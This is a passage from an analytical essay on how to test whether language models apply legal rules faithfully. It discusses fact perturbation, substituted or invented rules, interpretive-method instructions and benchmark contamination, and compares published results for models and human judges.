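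Some of those successes may have been easy. In the sample record that Chen and colleagues print, a bribery case receives three edits at once: an intermediary, a benefit, and the suspect's surrender to the police. Article 67, which covers surrender, should now apply. A model that had only learned to add Article 67 whenever the word "surrender" appears would get this case right. Mixed edits seem common, because over half the instances filed under "noise" have a changed gold label, which noise alone should never cause.

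LexGuard's advantage makes sense because the solver cannot use ethnicity if it does not appear in any of the formal conditions. But a language model still supplies the facts, and the paper's worked example shows how much depends on that step. The judgment records that police arrested a man called Gong for selling two grams of methamphetamine, and that he had earlier spent time in administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. The extracted facts wrongly include that Gong turned himself in and had previous convictions. The solver applied the conditions correctly to those facts, and so confirmed the articles on surrender and on repeat offenders.

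### A war-crimes appeal

Legal scholars ran experiments of this kind on people before anyone ran them on language models, and their results provide a rare human comparison. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case before an international tribunal. They varied whether a precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it, and whether the defendant appeared more or less sympathetic, which had no legal relevance. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions of the case.

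The results were nearly the opposite of what a textbook would predict. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) describes the decisions of 31 judges as strongly associated with sympathy and not with the law. The reverse was true of 91 students at elite American law schools.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same four versions. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and the defendant's character did not, so it resembled the students. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted from the paper and they lightly edited, describes how they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed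 them as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent, which is better evidence than a score on exam questions. The appeal came from a real case, so its outcome may well have been in GPT-4o's training data, but recalling that outcome would have led to the same decision in all four versions.

I would be more careful about calling the result correct. The 2016 paper describes the precedent as weak, and a court may have good reason not to follow a weak precedent. So the precedent is not a material change in the strict sense, because it need not alter the verdict. GPT-4o gave weight to the right kind of consideration, but the result doesn't show that it gave the right amount. It could also have been siding with whichever party had a precedent to cite, regardless of what the precedent held. An authority swap is needed to separate those possibilities.

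The evidence from human judges is also limited. About eight of the 31 judges read each of the four versions, so one judge deciding differently would change a group's result by about 12 percentage points. Because each judge read only one version, the study also cannot show that any particular judge would have switched. A tester can give the same model all four versions, as many times as the budget allows.

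### A car accident in the wrong state

The second experiment has a more reliable gold label. When a car accident involves people from another state, an American court must first choose which state's law to apply. Some states use a rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a standard, a more open test that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If both parties live in the same state, courts using the standard tend to apply that state's law to matters such as how much compensation one owes the other.

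Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, built a fictitious accident around this difference. The court was in Wyoming, which has the rule, or in South Dakota, which has the standard. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other of the two. The facts also made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic, which should not matter. That gives eight versions, and leaving sympathy aside, the expected answers are these:

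| | Accident in Kansas, both parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Court in Wyoming | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| Court in South Dakota | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

The design is clever because no single fact determines the answer. Moving the accident changes the result in both courts, but in opposite directions. Someone who always applied the law of the place of the accident, or always chose Nebraska, would be right in exactly half the versions.

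Sixty-one federal judges took part, and each had 50 minutes. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. In a 2021 draft, they noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Spamann and Klerman later added that judges who should have used the open standard tended to decide by the place of the accident instead.

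In a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the problem to GPT-5. The model reached the legally correct outcome 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. The judges showed two habits: applying the law of the place of the accident, and awarding full compensation regardless. In this balanced design, a person following either habit would score about 52%.

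Posner and Saran define an error as a departure from the law, and they acknowledge that this may be unfair to judges applying a standard, which leaves room for discretion. The Wyoming half of the experiment, which used a rule, therefore has more reliable gold labels for testing whether a model follows a method. Judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether judges should ever depart from the rules is a separate question.

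The two human studies also differ on sympathy, which was strongly associated with decisions in the war-crimes appeal but had no detectable effect in the car accident case. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner contrasted formalist machines with judges who respond to fairness and sympathy. Both experiments support the claim that the machines are formalist, but the evidence that judges respond to sympathy comes mainly from the war-crimes appeal.

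### What a perfect score on one doctrine shows

GPT-5 got all eight versions right, which simpler strategies would rarely or never do. Guessing at random between the two states would succeed once in 256 attempts on average. A model that always chose the same state, always used the place of the accident, or treated every court alike would get half the versions wrong. Whatever process produced GPT-5's verdicts, it combined the locations of the court and the accident correctly.

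The experiment does not rule out one obvious alternative explanation, that the model follows a shortcut. The "most significant relationship" test asks a court to weigh several connections, including where the injury happened, where the careless act took place, where each party lives, and where their relationship was centred. In this experiment, the parties always shared a home state. A model using the shortcut "in South Dakota, the law of a shared home state applies" would therefore score 100% without weighing these connections. The shortcut would give no answer if the driver came from Iowa and the passenger from Nebraska.

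That shortcut would be easy to learn, because an accident away from home is a standard classroom problem in this area of law and the human experiment was public by 2021. Running the same eight versions a thousand more times would show that the model is consistent on those eight, but almost nothing about how it handles other doctrines, or even less straightforward accidents under the same one. With the same effort, it would be more informative to give the parties different home states, change where the driver was careless, and see whether the verdict changed accordingly.

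### Everyday moral disputes

Moral questions seldom have a correct answer as firm as Wyoming's, so researchers who study them mostly test whether a model's verdict stays the same when morally irrelevant details change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. It drew only on posts from January to March 2025, to reduce the chance that the models being tested had trained on them. A different model rewrote each post in 11 ways meant to leave the moral conflict intact. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to give a verdict.

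Their study is especially useful because it includes a noise floor, which is how often a model changes its verdict when the case stays the same. This rate was 4% to 13%, depending on the model. Trivial edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what one would expect from asking twice without any edits, so it is not good evidence that details like the weather affect the models' moral judgments.

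Changing the narrator's point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. The rewriting model retold each story either in the third person or in the first person without the forum's jargon. In 37.9% of disputes, the verdict stayed the same under the trivial edits but changed with the point of view. In a deposit dispute, for example, a model might decide for the landlord when the landlord tells the story, but for the tenant when a bystander tells the same facts.

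A third group of edits added a short remark. Narrators were blamed more when they mentioned that most people thought they had overreacted, or that they had behaved this way before. Narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong were often blamed more too. I doubt that all these edits are irrelevant to the verdict. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" tells the reader about the narrator's conduct, and a thoughtful friend might reasonably consider it. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one preserved the core conflict, but a remark can affect who is to blame without changing the conflict.

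The largest effect came from the instructions. On a sample of 1,200 texts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model explained itself before giving a verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions. Only 67.6% of verdicts matched across the two structured formats, and 35.7% matched across all three formats. Measurement error probably explains part of why the second figure is so low. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which another model had to sort into the five categories. Two human annotators who did the same sorting agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time, though they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame at all.

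*Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, 2025) reports that changing a question's format can also lead models to very different conclusions about what a legal text means. A tester who uses one format for the original case and another for the edited one may therefore measure the effect of the format rather than the effect of the changed facts. But a test that uses only one format would not reveal a model that passes every pair in that format and fails many in another.

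Verdicts were least stable where a model's answers were already inconsistent, and they were most likely to flip in disputes where nobody was at fault. This weakens the result a little, because switching between two defensible verdicts on a close case is not clearly an error of method. It is an error when the switch depends on something irrelevant, and the effect of viewpoint is too large to be explained by close cases and chance alone.

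### Official-looking text

Some irrelevant additions are harder to ignore because they look like law. When Molfetta and colleagues altered the documents behind their questions on European Union law, accuracy fell sharply. GPT-OSS 20B answered 88.4% of the questions correctly with sound documents, 35.7% with a fifth of the passages altered, and 14.8% with all of them altered.

The first drop is more troubling. When every passage is false, a model that follows the documents has some excuse, since it may be applying the law as supplied. But a careful reader has a chance to notice an inconsistency when four out of five passages are still accurate, and the model still scored below the 53.9% it had achieved from memory without documents. With the same proportion of passages altered in medical texts, it scored 65.2%.

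Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to misleading authority. On altered legal texts, the small Llama 3.1 8B did best and GPT-OSS 120B did worst, which fits that conclusion. But the pattern doesn't hold clearly within model families. Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than Qwen-3 4B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B were almost level. The models also come from different developers with different training, so size may not be the cause.

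Whether a change to the supplied legal text should affect the verdict depends on whether the model should treat that text as the law or as evidence of what the law is. The tester has to decide this in advance and tell the model.

### How a summary of past cases could pass

Suppose a programmer fits a statistical model to ten thousand deposit disputes without giving it the statute. The model learns that the tenant's job doesn't predict the outcome, and that landlords who send lists late usually lose, but usually win if the tenant left no address. It would pass every pair in the table at the start of this section.

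Pairs of cases with closer dates would be harder for the program. If most landlords in the collection sent their lists within three weeks or after two months, the program might place the deadline at day 35 instead of day 30. It would then pass a test that compares day 20 with day 40 but fail on day 31. Testers should therefore include cases just inside and just outside each limit. But if the collection had enough disputes close to the limit, the program would learn the correct deadline from them.

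Fact perturbation can expose a program that only summarises past decisions statistically, where those decisions departed from the method. If judges in the collection had favoured sympathetic tenants, the program would too, and an invariance test would detect it. Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, which is some evidence that it was not simply reproducing how judges decide cases, but it might still have been reproducing how they explain their decisions. Posner pointed out in his lecture that models learn from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and a summary of that story would give weight to precedent and leave sympathy out.

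Suppose the legislature cuts the limit from 30 days to 10. Someone applying the new statute would return the deposit to the tenant in the day-20 case. The program would keep ruling for the landlord until enough new disputes had accumulated. No change to the facts under the old statute would have revealed this difference.

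## Can a model apply a rule that differs from the one it knows best?

Rule substitution keeps the facts of a case but replaces the governing rule with a rarer or invented one, which the prompt states in full. The two rules must lead to different verdicts. If a landlord has 15 days instead of 30 to send the tenant a list of deductions, a list sent on day 20 is late and the tenant gets the deposit back. A list sent on day 10 or day 40 would not work as a test, because the verdict is the same under both limits and a model that ignored the new one would still appear correct.

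A sensible second test substitutes a longer limit. With a 45-day limit and a list sent on day 40, the landlord wins under the new rule and loses under the old one. A model that simply favours tenants would pass the 15-day test but fail this one.

### Majority, minority and hypothetical rules

American states often answer the same legal question differently, so their laws provide alternatives to the rule a model knows best. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Doyle and Tucker compared majority rules, which most states have adopted, with minority rules, which few have, and hypothetical rules, which none has. They used the number of states that had adopted a rule as a rough measure of how often it appears in training data.

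The rules came from three areas: damages (the money a losing party must pay), hearsay (when a court may consider statements made outside court) and noncompete agreements (promises not to work for a rival after leaving a job). For example, most states enforce reasonable noncompete agreements, while California enforces almost none. A hypothetical rule might make an agreement enforceable only if the employee signed it in green ink.

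For each area, Doyle and Tucker wrote 8 to 12 straightforward sets of facts whose outcome depended on which rule was applied. Every query began with the same instruction to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, followed by one of the rules and one set of facts.

Models did best on majority rules, worst on minority rules, and in between on hypothetical ones. A model that followed the method should have done about equally well on all three, since the prompt supplied the rule and the facts were easy. Doyle and Tucker conclude that performance on legal tasks may depend more on similarity to training data than on a general ability to reason about law. They also suggest that common rules may interfere with uncommon ones that contradict them.

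The experiment has only 24 to 36 sets of facts in all, so each set accounts for three or four percentage points of a model's score on one kind of rule. A few odd cases could therefore produce a small gap.

### Why the middle position matters

Rarity alone cannot explain why the minority rules are harder than the hypothetical ones, since no state has the hypothetical rules and the training data should contain almost nothing about them. Interference is a plausible explanation. The facts resemble those of many noncompete disputes that courts decided under the majority rule, and this may lead the model to the usual result even though the prompt states a different rule.

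But hypothetical rules contradict the majority rule too, so contradiction alone doesn't explain why models score higher on them than on minority rules. Perhaps legal texts that describe a minority rule usually mention the majority rule in the next sentence, so stating the minority rule prompts the model to recall the majority one. Or perhaps a rule about green ink is so odd that remembered cases have little effect on the model's answer. Both explanations are guesses, and both fit the order of the scores.

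Models may also score higher on hypothetical rules than on minority rules because a hypothetical rule sometimes gives the same answer as the majority rule. Some legal questions have only two answers, such as whether a court may admit a piece of evidence. If the majority and minority rules give opposite answers to such a question, the hypothetical rule must agree with one of them. Suppose a model falls back on the majority rule in 30% of cases, whatever the prompt states, and otherwise applies the stated rule perfectly. It would score 100% on majority rules and 70% on minority rules that always give the opposite answer. If the hypothetical rule agreed with the majority rule in half the cases, the model would score 85% on it. This model would produce the order Doyle and Tucker found without being any better at applying invented rules than real minority ones.

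A rule's complexity and wording could also matter. A real minority rule may have more conditions than one a researcher made up, or be worded more awkwardly. *RuleArena* (2024), a benchmark on airline baggage fees, basketball transactions and taxes, found that models confused similar rules and made arithmetic mistakes even after identifying the right one. A model can make either kind of mistake even when it knows no other rule better.

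A tester could separate these explanations by giving the rules the same length and number of conditions, and by presenting a real minority rule as the law of an invented country. Wrong answers can also help separate them, at least when more than two answers are possible. For example, if the majority rule awards $10,000, the minority rule $20,000 and the hypothetical rule $35,000, interference should make wrong answers cluster at $10,000, while trouble with complicated rules should scatter them more widely.

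Chess allows a cleaner comparison in one respect, because models can play the same positions under two sets of rules, so differences between positions can't explain the results. In atomic chess, a capture also destroys the pieces around it. Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* tests Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 positions where the best move under standard rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. The models' moves lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their estimated chance of winning under atomic rules as under standard ones. More reasoning effort reduced the gap. The experiment supports the idea that standard habits interfere with applying the atomic rules, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because atomic chess is also rarer and harder to calculate than ordinary chess.

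### Invented statutes

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme gave GPT-3 questions based on American tax law and found that its knowledge of the real statutes was imperfect. They then wrote simple artificial statutes that it could not have seen in training, and GPT-3 did poorly even on straightforward questions about them.

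That result is now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3 came well before models trained to reason at length, but the worry behind it remains. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found that test material in the training data (contamination) can inflate scores on tax-law reasoning. They built a new set of tests and used it to compare language models working alone with systems in which a model translates the statute into formal conditions and a solver draws the conclusion.

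Doyle and Tucker's hypothetical rules are a more recent version of the invented statute. GPT-3's failure suggested that the obstacle was unfamiliar law. If newer models handle invented rules better than real minority rules, unfamiliarity is probably no longer the main difficulty. A test that uses only invented rules could then miss the worst failures, so it also needs real rules that conflict with a well-known majority rule.

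### Choosing between an old law and a new one

In Doyle and Tucker's experiment, the prompt tells the model which rule to apply, but lawyers often have to work that out for themselves. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law generally still governs earlier events. A court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a loan guarantee from 2016 may therefore have to apply a statute that has since been repealed.

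Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, built a benchmark from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Models had to name the legal provisions that applied, using the facts and the plaintiff's claims but not the court's reasoning. The score is the number of provisions the model cited correctly, in both article and version, divided by the number of distinct provisions cited by the model, the court or both. In samples of 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases, repeated four times, all nine models scored above 70% when the Civil Code governed and below 25% when older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors, weighted by case, came from citing the Civil Code instead of an earlier statute.

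Ignorance of the older law is unlikely to be the main cause. When Huang and colleagues asked the models which of two statutes a provision came from, the models were right at least 88% of the time. They also scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about when each law applies. Rarity isn't an obvious explanation either, since some of the old statutes were in force for decades and lawyers must have written a great deal about them.

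Extra reasoning helped some models but not others. On old-law cases, GPT-5.4 rose from 2% with no reasoning to 24% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 1% and 3% at every setting. A reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the new law applied retroactively helped more, even though it included no rule for choosing which version of the law to apply. At high effort, the reminder raised GPT-5.4 to 42% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from under 15% to 47%, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 10%.

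Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but don't use it by default. That seems plausible, but they tested the reminders only on old-law cases. A reminder about timing might push a model towards older law whatever the facts, which would raise its score on these cases and lower it on new-law ones. The right test would give the same reminder in both kinds of case. The Civil Code also kept much of the older statutes' content, so citing the wrong version would not always have changed who won.

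Models can also make the opposite error. Molfetta and colleagues report that models tend to over-trust false but official-looking text when it conflicts with what they have learned, as happened with the altered European Union documents. So models don't consistently favor either memory or the text they are given. Perhaps memory is less likely to override a changed date in a document than a rule that reverses the usual result in a familiar kind of dispute.

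### Telling a model how to read the rule

Two judges can agree on a rule's wording but interpret it differently. Textualists rely mainly on what the words mean, while purposivists give more weight to the rule's purpose. If the landlord hands over the list in person instead of sending it, a strict textualist might rule for the tenant, while a purposivist would probably rule for the landlord. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes similar conflicts in everyday rules, such as a ban on shoes meant to keep a floor clean.

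A tester can therefore change the interpretive method while keeping the rule and facts the same. One prompt tells the model to decide by the rule's text, and another tells it to decide by the rule's purpose. The verdicts should differ when the landlord delivers the list by hand and agree when they post it on day 20.

Reading the model's explanation cannot replace this comparison, because a model told to be a textualist can easily write about dictionaries and plain meaning and then give the verdict it would have given anyway. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that experiments with model-written interpretation have shown that persuasive, law-like prose can exist without legal reasoning. Coan and Surden (2025) similarly argue that in constitutional law, a convincing and apparently neutral analysis can hide the model's implicit value choices.

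The most relevant recent evidence on verdicts is *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), which asked ten models to predict how US Supreme Court justices would answer a yes-or-no legal question. The models received the facts, the question and a profile of the justice, but not the justice's name. The models had derived the profile from the justice's earlier opinions. It placed the justice on 14 scales, including text versus purpose and strict rules versus practical consequences.

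Each of the 110 test cases had one majority opinion and one dissent, which answered the question in opposite ways. Without a profile, the model saw the same input whichever justice it was predicting, so it was bound to be right exactly half the time. These are the average results:

| | Correct for the majority's author | Correct for the dissent's author | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
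| With profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

The profiles changed more than the models' vocabulary. If they had only made the answers less stable, the overall score would have stayed at 50%. Instead, it ranged from 51.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 71.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. But even with the dissenter's profile, the models gave the majority's answer about 59% of the time. Memory of the cases may partly explain this. Without a profile, the models matched the Court's decision in 91% of cases, while always giving the more common of the two answers would have matched it in only 57%. Zheng and colleagues accept that the models may remember these cases, and propose tests with unfamiliar cases and altered profiles.

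It is harder to tell whether the models used the interpretive method or guessed at the justice's politics. The text-or-purpose scale improved predictions when it was the only scale in the profile, but so did 12 of the other 13. Removing the most openly political scale, which contrasts American conservatism with liberalism, still left an average gain of 10.1 percentage points. But several of the remaining scales, such as formal versus substantive equality, also carry political information. A model could infer that a justice was conservative and predict the conservative result without using the interpretive method. Cases where a strict reading of the text leads to a liberal result would help separate these explanations.

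Predicting a judge's decisions is also different from following an instruction, because a justice may depart from a favourite method, and a model that applied the method faithfully would then score lower. In the war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran did tell GPT-4o to consider sympathy, but the instruction seems to have changed its vocabulary more than its verdicts.

### When the wording of the question decides

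American judges often interpret a text by asking what its words would mean to ordinary speakers, and some have consulted language models to find out. The federal judge Kevin Newsom did so in an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and he discussed the models' answers in his opinion.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested how stable such answers are. They gave 15 models 138 scenarios about insurance coverage and asked about each in nine ways. Some versions reversed "yes or no", some added "not", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B. All nine versions produced the same judgment about coverage in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

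Some of the questions would confuse people too, such as whether one disagrees that John is not covered. But after the researchers set aside the four versions whose answers most often differed from the rest, the other five still agreed only 33% of the time. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so their answers can't have depended on the meaning of the disputed words.

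The researchers also collected answers from about 30 ordinary speakers for each scenario, and GPT-4 came closest to matching them. With the plain question and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, its probabilities predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". In one scenario it got wrong, a policy covered a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". A sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged the walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The question asked specifically about the words "internal source", and a bathtub is arguably an internal source, so GPT-4 may have overlooked that paint isn't water.

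These results probably understate what current models can do. The 15 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and none was a reasoning model, as Purushothama noted in the 2025 version of the study. The researchers also determined each answer from the probabilities of the first word, so the models could not work through the problem before answering.

The experiment still provides a control that any test of interpretive instructions needs. A tester should write several equivalent versions of the instruction to interpret by text and count how many verdicts change between them. If rewording the instruction changes as many verdicts as replacing "text" with "purpose" does, the test has found no effect of the interpretive method.

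## How can evaluators build cases a model has never seen?

If evaluators invent a new rule, a model cannot have memorized the answers under it. But evaluators usually want to know how a model applies real rules, so they need cases it has never seen.

The easiest way to build a case a model has never seen is to rewrite an old one after the model's training cut-off. In the deposit dispute, an evaluator could change the broken door to a cracked sink and the nurse to a plumber, but still have the list go out on day 20. The gold label still applies as long as the rewrite keeps every fact that the rule makes relevant.

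An evaluator can also write the method as a formula and have a program generate the facts. A short script could pick a day between 1 and 60, decide at random whether the tenant left an address, and compute the verdict. It could produce thousands of cases in a second, and every verdict would be right unless the formula misstated the rule or the wording of a case didn't match its facts.

Some disputes, such as whether captioned photographs count as a written list, can't be settled by a formula, so experts have to write both the cases and the answers. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners wrote three exam questions and their gold answers before the researchers collected any responses, so no model could have seen them online. But the study's main finding was that the examiners' interpretations varied, so a gold answer may depend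 on who wrote it.

Once these cases and their answers are online and a developer trains a new model on them, they are no longer novel to that model. Evaluators can rerun the script to replace its cases immediately, while the experts have to write new ones from scratch. However, a developer could also run the script to produce training material.

### Why a recent date is not enough

A model can sometimes answer a case from memory even when the case is newer than its training data. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims checked by professional fact-checkers in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write fact-checks from memory, then compared the models' evidence with the professionals'. Between 17% and 29% of the claims that postdated the models' training were still potentially contaminated, mostly because facts that were already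 public could settle them.

Law differs from fact-checking here because lawyers are supposed to know the old material. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that models predict most court rulings from precedent and procedural history that are years older than the decision. A model following the legal method would use those precedents without knowing the ruling. Telling a model to disregard what it knows about an old case does not make the case new to it. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to predict a 2018 disability ruling using only information from before the end of 2017, and all five of its supporting claims described the ruling itself.

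Developers who check training data for test questions use finer categories. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two language models, distinguishes direct copies, paraphrases that change irrelevant details, problems whose solution yields the test answer, and problems that need the same method with different numbers. By this standard, the cracked-sink case is a paraphrase of the broken-door case, and a model trained on the broken-door case has an unfair advantage.

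The last category is less of a problem for a test of method-following. A student who has practised on fifty deposit disputes with different dates has learned the rule, as the teacher intended. Such practice is a problem only if the cases share a shortcut with the test, for example if the tenant always left an address.

### Guide dogs and squawking parrots

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used rewritten cases in five experiments covering 13 models. They studied everyday rules whose text and purpose can agree or conflict. In one scenario, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers.

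| | Published vignette | New vignette |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the text and defeats the purpose | A man brings his unruly dog | A woman brings her noisy dog |
| Breaks only the text | A blind man brings a well-trained guide dog | A disabled man brings a well-behaved service dog |
| Defeats only the purpose | A man brings a naughty monkey | A woman brings a squawking parrot |
| Does neither | Colleagues meet over dinner | Two friends have lunch |

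The other rules banned vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. In the first experiment, 115 people rated on a seven-point scale whether the person had broken the rule. Each participant read all 16 versions of either the published or the new vignettes. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answered the same questions 240 times each. The latest training cut-off was May 2024, before the new vignettes went online.

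Text and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model, in the new vignettes as well as the old. Nunes and colleagues had matched the two sets carefully and predicted that, for both people and models, text and purpose would each matter as much in the new set as in the old. Instead, text mattered a little less in the new set. Its estimated effect fell from 3.08 to 2.78 for people, and from between 3.08 and 4.2 to between 2.62 and 3.54 for the models. The researchers conclude that the models detected a subtle difference that the people who wrote the vignettes had missed.

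This result is impressive because nobody had published the difference, so a model could not have memorised it. Memorisation could still explain part of the result, though. Earlier research on the published vignettes had found that people relied more on text than on purpose. A model that remembered some of that research would lean towards the text more in those vignettes than in the new ones, as the models did. The human ratings show that the two sets differ, but not how much of the models' shift is due to that difference.

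The second experiment used four newer and mostly smaller models, four versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and a reversed rating scale. The new vignettes were already online by then, so Nunes and colleagues do not claim that these models had never seen them. Text and purpose still affected every model's ratings in the expected direction, and the shift away from text appeared again. Across prompts and scales, the correlation between the models' average ratings and people's had a median of 0.91 and a minimum of 0.78.

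A model's ratings can correlate strongly with people's even if the model ignores a rule's purpose. Suppose breaking the text raises people's average rating by 3 points and defeating the purpose raises it by 2. A model that ignored purpose would still correlate with people at 3/√(3² + 2²), or about 0.83, because it would be right about the easy cases and half right about the hard ones. Measuring the effects of text and purpose separately gives better evidence than the overall correlation.

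### Telling a model to hurry

People judge rules differently under time pressure. In an earlier experiment by Brian Flanagan and colleagues, some participants had to answer within four seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Those who waited gave more weight to the rule's text (an effect of 0.66, compared with 0.48 for those who answered quickly) and less to its purpose (0.24 compared with 0.39).

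Nunes and colleagues gave models the same scenarios with a reminder either that they had only four seconds or that they must reflect for 15 seconds. The models replied with a single number in both cases, so the reminder could not change how much time they had to compute an answer. A model that had only learned the published results should reproduce the human pattern, while a competent one should ignore the reminder and so differ from people.

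Instructions to reflect or hurry had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, but they changed the judgments of Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus. Gemini judged that conduct violating only a rule's text had broken the rule 70% of the time when told to reflect and 54% when told to hurry. For Claude, the figures were 98% and 89%. People shift in the same direction. But hurried people are also more likely to judge that conduct defeating only a rule's purpose breaks the rule, whereas Gemini showed no difference there and Claude became slightly less likely to judge it a violation.

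The reminder affected all four of the newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted as people do, but GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to reflect, the opposite of what people do. Only two of the eight models therefore behaved as the competence hypothesis predicts. Nunes and colleagues accept that the memorisation objection seems stronger for the smaller models, but note that the effects of the reminder often disappeared when the prompt changed, while the effects of text and purpose did not.

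The human-like shifts may also have come from the system prompts, which told the newer models that they were participants in a study. A model could reasonably take that as an instruction to predict what a hurried participant would answer. It would then reproduce the human pattern even if it had not memorised the experiment and was no worse at applying rules.

In the final experiment, five reasoning models answered at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that changes how much they compute. Effort made no detectable difference for three models, including GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat less weight to the rule's text as effort rose, and GPT-OSS 120B found more violations at low effort. Nunes and colleagues compare this stability to how people apply a familiar concept without working through steps. They also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning, which was mostly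 about the rule's text, even in cases where the conduct defeated only the rule's purpose.

### Does matching people show that a model followed a method?

Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models have a "generalisable, standing semantic competence" in applying rules. They also say that agreement with people is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence, as their own design shows. Nobody told the 115 participants how to interpret the rules. A strict textualist should say that the blind man broke the ban on dogs, and a thorough purposivist should say that he didn't. The average human rating mixes both opinions, so a model that matches it is following neither method. When text and purpose conflict, the experiment has only these averages to compare models with, not correct answers.

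The results do support the narrower claim that the models' answers depended on two considerations that most legal methods make relevant, even in wordings the first group of models had not seen. A model that relied only on remembered answers would not have shown this dependence. But the four rules themselves were not new, and one was the much-discussed ban on vehicles in the park.

It is also unclear whether the rule's purpose always caused the change in ratings. Many countries require restaurants to admit guide dogs, so a model could excuse the blind man by recalling that law. A silent puppy asleep in a closed basket would be a better test, because it violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and no well-known exception covers it.

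### Letting a program work out the tax

A solver can provide more reliable gold labels than a poll. Kordjamshidi and colleagues built their tax-law tests from SARA, an existing set of cases with sections of the US tax code in English and in Prolog, a logic programming language. They changed the numbers in the statutes, the cases, or both, and used Prolog to recalculate the answers. They also paraphrased some cases without changing any numbers. The table shows the percentage of answers that models got right without a solver.

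| Task and model | Original | New case numbers | New rule numbers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a statement about the tax: GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Judge a statement about the tax: Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| Judge a statement about the tax: GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| Calculate the exact tax: GPT-5 | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| Calculate the exact tax: Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 74 | 75 | 73 |
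| Calculate the exact tax: GPT-4o | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |

Paraphrasing made little difference. GPT-5 scored 90% on the non-numerical cases before and after.

The score drops in the upper rows look like a sign of memorisation. The models with the best original scores lost the most, and they also did best on a quiz in which they had to pick SARA's original wording out of a set of paraphrases. The quiz gave a contamination estimate of at least 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 25% for GPT-4o.

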